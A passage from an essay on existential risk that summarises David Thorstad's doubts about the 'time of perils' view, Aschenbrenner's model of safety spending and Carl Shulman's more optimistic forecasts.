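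Landry appeals to Rice's theorem elsewhere, but this argument depends on physics and natural selection. Even a perfect program checker would not make the machinery's physical side effects easier to track. The argument applies only to civilizations that build self-sustaining machinery, which Landry and Ellen want people never to build.

### Will the risk actually fall?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect existential risk to become very low. His paper *High risk, low reward* is mainly about how much good we do by reducing the risk this century. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe now gains much less than it would at 0.1%, when humanity can expect to survive nearly a thousand.

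Many people who think the risk is high now also believe in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. On this view, the value of reducing today's risk depends heavily on how safe the later period is. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and lower from then on. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 160 extra centuries of human life if the later risk is 0.01% per century, but only 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1%.

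Thorstad sees no strong reason to expect such a fall in risk. People who believe in the time of perils usually attribute today's risk to powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks this suggestion lacks detail. Greater unity, for example, would encourage governments to protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, that would multiply the number of people its government tries to protect by only twenty, and the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

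Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As a society gets richer, further consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose, so it makes sense for the society to spend a growing share of its income on safety. Under some conditions, the best policy reduces the risk towards zero fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. He objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the risk is supposed to come from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. And countries may spend far less than the best policy requires, because each would prefer the others to pay.

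Carl Shulman is more optimistic. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes his view that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives that long. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to protect them from engineered diseases. He also expects local manufacturing to let industry regrow after a disruption. Thorstad finds specific mechanisms like these missing in Ord, but they are still predictions and mostly concern dangers other than AI.

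Thorstad and Shulman disagree about technology, economics and politics, and neither argues from undecidability. Thorstad also sets aside, as too large for his paper, the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single system capable of managing every other risk. The total risk would then depend mostly on whether that system could be trusted.
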